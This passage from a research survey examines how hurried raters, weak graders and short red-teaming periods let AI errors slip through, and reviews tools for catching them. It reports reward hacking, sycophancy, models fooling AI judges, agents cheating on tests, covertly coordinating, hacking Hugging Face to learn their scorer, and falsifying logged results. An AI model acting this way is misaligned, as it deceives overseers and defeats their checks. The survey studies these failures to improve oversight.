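Newer studies mostly use a weak automatic grader, which is much easier to vary, instead of hurried human evaluators. Nobody appears to have repeated the human part of Wen and colleagues' experiment with its problems fixed.

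One study of medical answers in the survey by Gupta and Joshi was consistent with the theory. An AI judge compared each answer with a list of criteria. When the judge was weak, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training, but there was no such trend with a strong judge.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found no such growth in programming. As mentioned earlier, weak tests in this study inflated the training score but hardly affected accuracy on other problems. Zhang trained a small model on 250 short tasks, five times with about three tests per task and five times with about a hundred.

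The share of programs that wrongly passed the weak tests stayed at roughly its starting level over 400 steps of training. The model had produced the same wrong outputs before training. Zhang therefore concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones. Two other small models gave similar results.

This result seems to conflict with the programming result of Wen and colleagues, who also rewarded programs for passing a few easy tests. But Zhang only counted how many wrong programs passed the tests, and did not measure whether the remaining errors were harder for people to notice. Zhang's tasks were also shorter and easier than the puzzles in APPS, so the models could earn much of their reward by writing correct programs.

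In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing cheap and careful labels. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using AI graders that differed widely in price. Three of the strongest available models then scored the results. On one medical test, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.45 after training with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as the grader and 0.46 with the much more expensive Grok 4.20. But very weak graders could do harm, and one left the smallest model well below its score before training.

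These results suggest that a developer often loses little by using a cheaper grader. They are weaker evidence about hidden errors, because Plesner and colleagues report overall scores without separating the errors by type. A model could gain points for completeness and lose as many for subtle mistakes, leaving its total unchanged. A cheap AI grader also differs from a person in a hurry, because it reads the whole answer every time.

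### What released models show

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues sorted answers from 32 models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families into correct answers, wrong answers and non-answers. The questions covered arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. Models that developers had tuned to follow instructions were right more often than the raw versions, but they also gave more wrong answers because they produced far fewer non-answers.

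For a user, this often turns an obvious failure into a hidden one. If a model answers a question about a nearby city with unrelated text, everyone can see that it has failed, but if it names the wrong city, the user has to look it up. Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge the answers and found few kinds of question where they reliably caught the wrong ones, mainly easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. People could tell which questions were hard but were not suspicious enough of the answers to them.

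The study does not show that hurried raters caused this change. Some of the tuned models learned from human ratings, but the tuned BLOOM models learned from examples of many tasks, without ratings. Models can also come to leave fewer questions unanswered because developers want them to try. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and most of the people who checked the answers were not experts.

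*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related change after RLHF. More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top rating, a 48% increase, but on a set of shopping tasks the model made more unsupported claims and used more vague or misleading language. Some of these faults, such as unsupported claims, take work to find, but empty rhetoric is easy to see, and raters may not mind it.

The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept such behaviour in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy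 in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The quick checks before release also missed the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and trusted the users' positive reaction. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

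The episode shows that quick approval can favour behaviour that a developer later considers a serious fault, but it is weaker evidence about hidden errors. A single flattering answer may be pleasant, and the fault becomes clear only over many conversations, so examining one answer for longer might not have helped much. The pattern became obvious within days once millions of people were using the model. OpenAI also changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

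### The missing experiment

In a direct test, researchers would take one model and one set of questions, randomly assign raters to spend one, five or thirty minutes on each comparison, and train a separate copy of the model on each group's labels. Everything else would stay the same, and the model would have all the information it needed to answer well. Careful checkers would then look for errors in the output of each copy and of the original model, without knowing which model produced which output.

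The checkers would need to sort the errors by how long they take to find. Researchers could measure this before training by timing other reviewers on a sample of the original model's output. Using a single figure for each model, or for the quality of the labels, would hide the most important result. In controlled tests with faulty checkers, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that their overall error rate was a poor guide to what happened in training.

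Three outcomes seem plausible.

| What training on quick labels does | Errors found in seconds, after one-minute labels | Errors that take many minutes, after one-minute labels |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches careful habits that prevent both kinds | Fewer | Fewer |
| Fixes only what reviewers notice | Fewer | About the same |
| Trades one kind for the other | Fewer | More |

If the third outcome is due to the time limit, the thirty-minute labels should produce a smaller increase in slow errors, or none.

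It would be important to count errors per hundred outputs rather than rely on the false approval rate, which can rise even when a model improves. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20 of every 100 outputs contain a 10-second error and 10 contain a 20-minute error. A one-minute reviewer approves about 32% of these faulty outputs. If training removes all the 10-second errors and changes nothing else, the model is better, but the reviewer approves 95% of the faulty outputs that remain.

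Researchers would also have to decide whether to give each copy the same number of labels or the same number of rating hours. In 500 hours, raters who spend one minute per label can supply 30,000 labels, while those who spend thirty minutes can supply only 1,000. Using equal numbers of labels would isolate the effect of a closer look. Using equal hours would be more useful to a developer with a fixed budget, and the copy trained on quick labels might then do better even if each label is worse.

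The final check should not depend only on a stronger AI model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models were trained against AI judges that reason before grading. The models learned to produce answers that also fooled the stronger reference judge. Human checkers with enough time, the source documents and the ability to run code would be safer, though they would also miss some errors.

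This would be expensive for a university but not for a large AI developer. Collecting 5,000 labels at each of the three time limits would take about 3,000 hours. Checking 500 outputs from each of the four models, with two people each spending an hour on every output, would take another 4,000. At $30 an hour, the human work would cost roughly $210,000, and more if the task required specialists. By comparison, Wen and colleagues used about 150 hours of human work. Checking 500 outputs per model would give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in slow errors from 10% to 16% of outputs, ignoring differences between training runs.

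## What do short testing periods leave undiscovered in red-teaming?

Short testing periods probably miss failures that are rare, that appear only after long interaction, or that testers can notice only by reading long records closely. There is good evidence that outside testers often get about a week with a new model, but much less about what they would have found with more time.

### Why time counts twice

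A red-teamer, unlike a rater, has to make the model fail before anyone can notice the failure, and a time limit makes both steps less likely to succeed. Suppose a failure appears in 1% of test conversations. A team that has time for 200 conversations, and reads them well enough to recognise the failure 80% of the time, has about an 80% chance of finding it at least once. With half as many conversations, the chance falls to 55%. If the testers also read faster and recognise the failure only half the time, it falls to 39%.

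Developers can train a model only on the failures that somebody reports. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early red-teaming effort at Anthropic, which paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make AI models say harmful things and collected 38,961 attempts. Most workers could finish at least two sets of five conversations an hour, so a conversation took about six minutes at most. It usually had no more than four exchanges.

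At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues used these choices to train the reward model for RLHF. The larger RLHF models were harder to attack than the smaller ones according to the reward model's scores, but the workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. Even the favourable result covers only short conversations like those that supplied the training data.

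The pay encouraged workers to make many attempts, and some wrote one template and changed a word or two each time. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attempts. The researchers saw no attempts to misuse the models' ability to write code, and in their own informal tests they found kinds of successful attack that were missing from the released data. Haste may explain part of these gaps, but the researchers also knew the models better than the workers did, and the workers' instructions didn't mention code.

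People also disagreed about which attempts had succeeded. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attacker's success on a five-point scale. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they left out the attacker. Some replies took specialist knowledge to judge, for example to tell whether dangerous-sounding chemistry would work, and the researchers didn't know which workers had that knowledge.

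### Estimating what the testers have not seen

The Good-Turing rule gives a rough estimate of what is left. Alan Turing developed it during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes, according to Böhme's *STADS* (2018), which applies it to automatic software testing. If each trial shows at most one kind of failure, the chance that the next trial shows a new kind is about

(kinds of failure seen exactly once) / (number of trials)

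If 10 kinds of failure each appear only once in 500 trials, the estimated chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind is 10/500, or 2%. The 500 includes trials in which nothing went wrong.

This works because the next trial is in almost the same position as a randomly chosen one of the 500 would be if it hadn't happened yet. The chosen trial would show something new only if its failure appeared in none of the other 499, which is true of 10 of the 500.

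Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose using the rule to decide when software is ready for release. On average, the rule slightly overstates the risk, which is safer than understating it. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and only 25 trials, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true figure was 27.7%. But a single estimate can easily be too low, as it was in 47% of the simulation's runs.

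The 2% estimate applies to users only if the trials are a random sample of what users do, and red-team trials rarely are. If every test conversation has at most four exchanges, the estimate leaves out any failure that needs forty. Templates can also make the estimate too low for original attempts. If 400 of the 500 trials were variations on one template, and all 10 of the failures seen once came from the other 100, the chance of a new failure in another original attempt is about 10%.

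Users also have far more time than testers. Even if they behave exactly like the testers, a 2% chance per conversation means that about 20,000 of their first million conversations will show a kind of failure that testing missed. Failures can remain even when the estimate is zero. One that appears in one conversation in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of turning up in 500 trials, but will turn up about 100 times in a million conversations. Someone who wants to cause harm can keep trying until something works.

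The rule also requires testers to record how often each kind of failure appeared, so a list that mentions every failure once is useless for this purpose. Failures that nobody recognised are missing from the count. When the developer retrains the model, the old count no longer applies, and testers have to start again.

### How long outside testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called the change "reckless". When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson defended the company's safety practices and pointed to its updated Preparedness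 Framework, which is its policy on severe risks.

Outside evaluators have described similar limits. In February 2025, METR received a version of GPT-4.5 one week before release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that two months later METR tested o3, another OpenAI model, "in a relatively short time" and with simple agent programs, and said that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* includes a correction that METR did not mean it had less time than for the earlier o1, though some readers had concluded that OpenAI had cut its time.

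*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. As of January 2026, no leading developer appeared to have given outside evaluators more than that.

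A voluntary framework announced in June 2026 lets the United States government access top models up to 30 days before release. This maximum is about as long as the European minimum of 20 business days.

Access can also change from one model to the next. In April 2026, Anthropic let the UK institute test Mythos, a model it had decided not to release publicly because of its hacking ability. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), though this doesn't show how long the testing took. In September, Anthropic reportedly gave the institute no access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch, while similar American organisations got access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute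 out.

### Did the short periods change what survived?

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given one to three weeks to test a model can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can run existing tests and try simple attacks, but they usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or rerun the ones that failed. Their claim is plausible, but it rests on evaluators' accounts and general reasoning. Nobody seems to have published a comparison in which one team tests a model for a week, another tests it for a month, and both report every failure they find.

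A longer period also has drawbacks. It can delay the release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so that evaluators spend part of their month on a version that nobody will use.

The best evidence that a larger budget changes test results concerns computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the UK institute warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests can understate how dangerous a model is in cybersecurity. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which hacking agents improved by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the text they could process. A short testing period limits how long agents can run, but these results concern what a model can do and provide little evidence about which unwanted behaviour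 testers overlook.

A failure that appears after release doesn't prove that testing was too short. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though some expert testers had doubts about it, so another week of the same testing might not have helped.

Some questions may be impossible to answer with any test before release. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it was reassured that the model's cheating was fairly easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But if a later model appears to cheat less, training may have removed the habit, or the model may have learned to hide it. METR says that evaluators can't tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

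### Agents produce more than anyone can read

An AI agent may take thousands of steps before it gives a result. Its transcript, or log, records these steps and often the reasoning behind them. Testers can now run agents much faster than people can read the transcripts, so reading is the newest bottleneck.

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) collected 21,730 agent runs on nine tests, containing more than 2.5 billion tokens of text. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 60 years of full-time work to read it all, although much of the text is probably repeated from one step to the next. The researchers therefore used AI models to search the logs. They found a serious bug in an agent program for a customer-service test, but only after paying for expensive runs with it. Kirgis and colleagues report that the logs also showed behavior that a pass-or-fail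 score does not record, such as agents looking up a test's answers online and refunding or charging customers more than twice the correct amount.

Kirgis and colleagues then examined an airline version of the customer-service test, using the logs of 13 models. AI judges flagged tasks that seemed wrongly marked, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models had hardly ever passed a faulty task all five times, so the original scores made them look much less capable than they were.

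The logs also showed that simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break company policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had about the same score.

A model's score can depend on how closely someone reads its output. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent program. METR used three methods to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

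| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated task length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for these tests to measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. The first comes from its usual method, but even that figure would be too high if some cheating went undetected. AI readers can help detect cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases.

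One objection to AI readers is that somebody has to check them too, which brings back the original problem. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the whole task, and they recommend comparing the AI's labels with human ones. This works well for a narrow question but is harder when investigators don't yet know what they are looking for.

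### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agents' transcripts recorded much of what they did, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been unaware of the attack.

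Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI first invited them for two days and then twice more, for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

A person would need about 50 hours to read a transcript of just one million tokens, so three people working ten hours a day for six days could have read three or four. The investigators therefore relied mostly on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, used about $400,000 worth of computing, and checked selected passages themselves. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly.

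The transcripts and messages revealed far more than a test score could. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They also wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got their answers.

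*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to notice. Better falsifications might have escaped them, although they saw no sign of any.

The AI readers made mistakes too. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's change to a Hugging Face project without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people alone could not have done the investigation in the time available. The researchers also couldn't rule out deliberate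 deception, since GPT-5.6 Sol had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack.

Comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong criticise the choice of reader, the small team and the narrow scope. OpenAI limited the investigation mainly to 7–13 July. Greenblatt notes, however, that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to break into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down. Other commenters reply that OpenAI did at least let the team return when its first data proved incomplete.

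Those return visits are unusually direct evidence of what a shorter investigation would have missed. On the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts and thought "PHASEONE", a word in the agents' messages, was a stage in one of their projects. On the third visit, with about a thousand more transcripts, the team learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the others' work. The extra data helped as well as the extra time, but a report written after the two planned days would have left out one of the main organisers.

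## How can the same reviewing time catch more errors?

The most promising way to catch more errors in the same time is to give reviewers specific suspected errors to check, because judging a suspected error is usually easier than finding one. AI models can now list suspected errors, although some are false and reviewers may stop looking for others. A developer also needs to know how many errors the current reviews miss, which requires carefully checking a random sample.

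### Checking a sample carefully

Suppose reviewers give each of 1,000 outputs a one-minute check and approve 90% of them. They then spend 30 minutes on each of 200 outputs, chosen at random from both the approved and the rejected ones. The careful checks show that 85% of the approved outputs and 20% of the rejected ones are right. The share of all outputs that are right is therefore about

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 78.5%

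and not the 90% that the quick checks suggested. This method is often called two-stage sampling. It also gives the false approval rate. About 13.5% of all outputs are wrong but approved and another 8% are wrong and rejected, so the quick check approves 63% of the wrong outputs (13.5/21.5).

The sample has to include approved outputs. A developer who rechecks only rejected ones will learn about wrongful rejections but nothing about the errors that got through. The approved outputs also have to be chosen at random. If the careful reviewers pick the ones that look most suspicious, they will find more errors but overestimate how often errors get through.

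With 200 careful checks, the estimate of 78.5% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The quick checks add little to this precision. Without them, a developer would need about 244 careful checks for the same margin, and the extra 44 would take 22 hours, compared with about 17 hours for the quick checks. The quick checks are more useful for removing wrong outputs, since they remove 80 of the 215.

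Random sampling is a slow way to find the other 135, since only 15% of the approved outputs contain an error. An AI model can help by flagging outputs that are likely to contain one. When McAleese and colleagues rechecked answers that a first rater had called "flawless", they were more likely to find a problem in the answers whose AI critiques scored highest. A developer could spend most of the time for careful review on such answers and the rest on a random sample, which would show what kinds of errors the AI model misses.

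### A few careful labels or many quick ones?

Developers face the same choice when they collect labels for training. Collecting more quick labels reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most hurried reviewers share.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often one kind of answer is better than another, and the true figure is near 50%. A quick label takes one minute, and on average the quick labels are off by 10 percentage points in the same direction. A careful label takes 30 minutes and has no such bias. The typical error of an estimate from n labels is

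√(b² + 0.25/n)

where b is the shared bias (0.1 for the quick labels and 0 for the careful ones) and 0.25/n is the effect of chance.

| Reviewing time | Typical error with quick labels | Typical error with careful labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11 points (120 labels) | 25 points (4 labels) |
| 12 hours | 10 points (720 labels) | 10 points (24 labels) |
| 100 hours | 10 points (6,000 labels) | 3.5 points (200 labels) |

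Quick labels are better for the first 12 hours and almost useless after that. If their bias were only 2 points, they would stay better for about 300 hours. Quick labels are therefore probably best for obvious errors, where hurried reviewers have little bias, and careful labels for hidden ones.

Careful labels are less attractive than they look in the table because a real reward model has to learn about many kinds of answer. If there are 50 unrelated kinds, 200 careful labels provide only four examples of each. A developer can combine quick and careful labels by collecting quick labels for every answer, carefully labeling a random sample to estimate how far off the quick labels are for each kind, and correcting the quick labels accordingly.

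Plesner and colleagues found, in work with AI graders, that cheap labels can also be good enough. Wu and colleagues found that marking individual errors can be more useful than comparing whole answers, and take no longer.

### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to critique code. The model is now several generations old, but the study is still useful because it compared people alone, the critic alone and the two together.

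To help OpenAI train CriticGPT, contractors planted bugs in code from ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the code, partly by whether a critique mentioned the planted bug. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained the critic to score highly on it. The planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. The contractors agreed less about critiques of unmodified code, and critics trained only on such critiques did much worse.

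CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed code. On natural bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Giving people its help produced a modest gain. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it made fewer false complaints than the critic alone but more than contractors without it. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. OpenAI could adjust the balance between real and false bugs by generating 28 critiques and choosing one by its score plus a bonus for each passage it flagged. It didn't know which balance would be best for training.

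False suggestions take time to dismiss. If a reviewer needs two minutes to judge each suggestion and one in four is right, the reviewer spends an average of eight minutes for each real error found. That is worthwhile in code that takes 50 minutes to review, but not when the reviewer would have seen the error at a glance.

The study mostly covered short pieces of code, not whole projects. McAleese and colleagues also assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training, because testing this directly was too expensive. They warn that the assumption could be wrong if a critic removes some human biases but adds a consistent bias of its own, which more labels would not correct.

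### Proposing errors and then checking them

OSVerify, the tool that found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints, uses separate components to search for errors and to check each suspected error. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, designed it for problems where AI systems produce many proofs, few are valid, and an expert has to read every proof the tool accepts.

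The cost to the expert depends on three things: the share of candidate proofs that are valid (v), the tool's false approval rate (a), and the share of valid proofs that it wrongly rejects (r). For each valid proof the expert finds, the number of proofs to read is

1 + (1 − v) × a / (v × (1 − r))

Without a filter, if 5% of candidate proofs are valid, the expert reads 20 proofs for each valid one. A tool that rejects 60% of the invalid proofs and 5% of the valid ones reduces this to 1 + (0.95 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.95), or 9. If half of the candidates were valid, the same tool would only reduce the number from 2 to about 1.4.

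Wrongly rejecting a valid proof may mean losing a discovery. The user therefore sets a limit on such rejections, and the tool tries to reject as many invalid proofs as it can within that limit. It works as follows:

1. An AI model splits the proof into two parts and usually splits each part again.
2. For the whole proof and for each part, the model lists possible errors and explains why each could make the proof invalid. It always sees the full proof, so it doesn't lose the context.
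3. A second component takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious. It repeats this 16 times, and the share of "serious" verdicts becomes the error's score.
4. The tool rejects the proof if its highest-scoring error is above a chosen threshold.

The design assumes that checking a suspected error is easier than judging a whole proof. Nie and colleagues tested this on proofs from First Proof. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the same AI model scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged specific suspected errors.

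They then compared OSVerify with a simpler method in which the model judges the whole proof 16 times and rejects it if enough verdicts are negative. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120b. They chose this fairly weak model to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve.

| Proofs | Repeated verdicts | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
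| Hard2Verify (competitions) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Each figure is the share of invalid proofs a method rejects when it is allowed to wrongly reject at most 5% of valid ones. If 5% of candidates are valid, repeated verdicts would leave the expert about 14 research proofs to read for each valid one, and untrained OSVerify would leave about 9.

Repeating the verdict more times didn't close the gap. The benefit levelled off within a few dozen verdicts, much as adding quick labels stops helping once the only error left is the bias they share. OSVerify did better even when both methods used the same amount of computing.

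These results are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same proofs they tested on. The results also depend heavily on the limit on wrongful rejections. When OSVerify had to keep every valid Putnam proof, the untrained version could not reject any invalid ones, while the trained version still rejected 86%.

Nie and colleagues used stronger commercial models for the eleven preprints. Experts confirmed that the mistakes were real, but their confirmation doesn't show how many false alarms they had to dismiss.

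The tool also found a mistake in an early version of a paper that proves the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed it. A different kind of search may find an error that repeated reviews of the same kind can keep missing.

### Why automatic graders approve flawed proofs

An automatic grader, like a hurried reader, can give credit to a proof that only looks complete. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found two common reasons. Sometimes the grader repeats a faulty step and accepts it. In other cases it detects a missing argument, supplies it, and approves the proof as if the author had included that argument.

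One remedy uses this second habit by telling the grader to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. The researchers also tried other instructions, such as following the logic step by step or looking for false lemmas. The grader found 137 of 140 known errors using 12 sets of instructions, compared with 108 using only the strictest set. But some of these instructions also led it to reject more than a third of correct proofs, so the final version ran 12 checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least 8. On one test, this raised a small model's accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, averaged over correct and incorrect proofs.

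Graders also do better when they can compare the proof with a correct solution. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), experts and then six AI models marked 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7. When the models saw only the problem and the proof, all six were too generous, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the best model, o3, was no longer too generous on average, but GPT-4o still gave 1.8 points too many.

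The best grader could help choose between proofs. When it picked one of 16 attempts at each problem, experts gave its picks an average of 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the experts' own picks and 2.48 for those of a simple right-or-wrong grader.

Newer models still have trouble with subtle planted errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 flawed versions of correct solutions to six Olympiad problems. Two experts' marks agreed at 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With standard grading methods, no AI model reached 0.70 even with a marking scheme, and the best score without one was 0.53. A research problem has no marking scheme or reference solution, so 0.53 is probably the better guide to how well a model would grade a research proof.

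Splitting a proof into pieces can help even without a reference solution. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an AI model rewrites a proof as short blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and then checks every block separately. In one example, a block showed that a set cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later block used this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is a much stronger claim. A reader who remembers the earlier result only roughly could easily miss the change, but it stands out when the block has to state its assumptions.

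This method found more errors than ordinary AI grading at the same rate of false alarms, including in research papers that their authors later corrected. Its weak point is that the model may accidentally change the proof while rewriting it, so the method includes an optional step that compares the new version with the original.

Models also tend to favour their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. Ospanov and colleagues expected a similar bias, so they didn't let the model that wrote their synthetic flawed proofs grade them. A developer who uses one model to both write and review answers has good reason to test the reviews against human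 judgements.

### Training models to write answers that are easier to check

A developer can train the model to produce answers in which errors are easier to see, instead of improving the reviewer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024).

OpenAI researchers first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. According to OpenAI, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models.

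The alternative is a game between two models. In each round, the researchers train a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then train a larger model, the prover, instructing it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns a high reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns one for wrong solutions that do. The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions, so the verifier becomes harder to fool with each round. At the end, the developer uses the helpful prover.

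This differs from rewarding approval alone, as ordinary RLHF does, because the helpful prover gains nothing by getting a wrong solution past the verifier.

Contractors with 45 seconds became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were right. But the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

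The sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. Such a model could plant errors to test reviewers or train critics, but a developer would not want to release it.

The relative size of the two models also mattered. The method worked with verifiers whose initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to check. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, which is another reason not to let a model check its own work.

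The experiment used one set of fairly easy problems with known answers. The researchers needed those answers to tell which solutions deserved the helpful reward. It is unclear whether the benefit would carry over to work such as a long report, which nobody can check automatically.

The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training another to turn the result into something people can check. Kim and Lee (2026) develop this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, where they train the solver only for correctness and then train a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions in checkable form. The rewritten solution may not show how the solver found its answer, but that doesn't matter to a reviewer who only needs to know whether the answer is right. Machine-checked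 proofs take the idea furthest, because a person has to examine only the formal statement.

### Do reviewers lean on the assistant?

An AI critic can reduce the number of errors a reviewer finds on their own. Suppose the reviewer finds 50% of the errors and the critic finds 70%. If they search separately and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 15% (0.5 × 0.3). If the reviewer only checks the critic's list, the two miss at least 30%, and more if the reviewer dismisses real errors on it.

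The contractors who worked with CriticGPT seem to have been closer to the second case. The critic's comments were already in the form when the contractors started. They often kept or deleted comments but less often added any, and their finished reviews were no more complete than the critic's own, though they removed some of its false complaints.

More recent studies also found that people depend on the quality of the help. The specialists in the 2026 study by Huang and colleagues became much more accurate with an AI system's help, but at first none of them corrected a mistake when the system was also wrong. In the 2025 experiment by Beck and colleagues, people sceptical of AI caught its errors more reliably.

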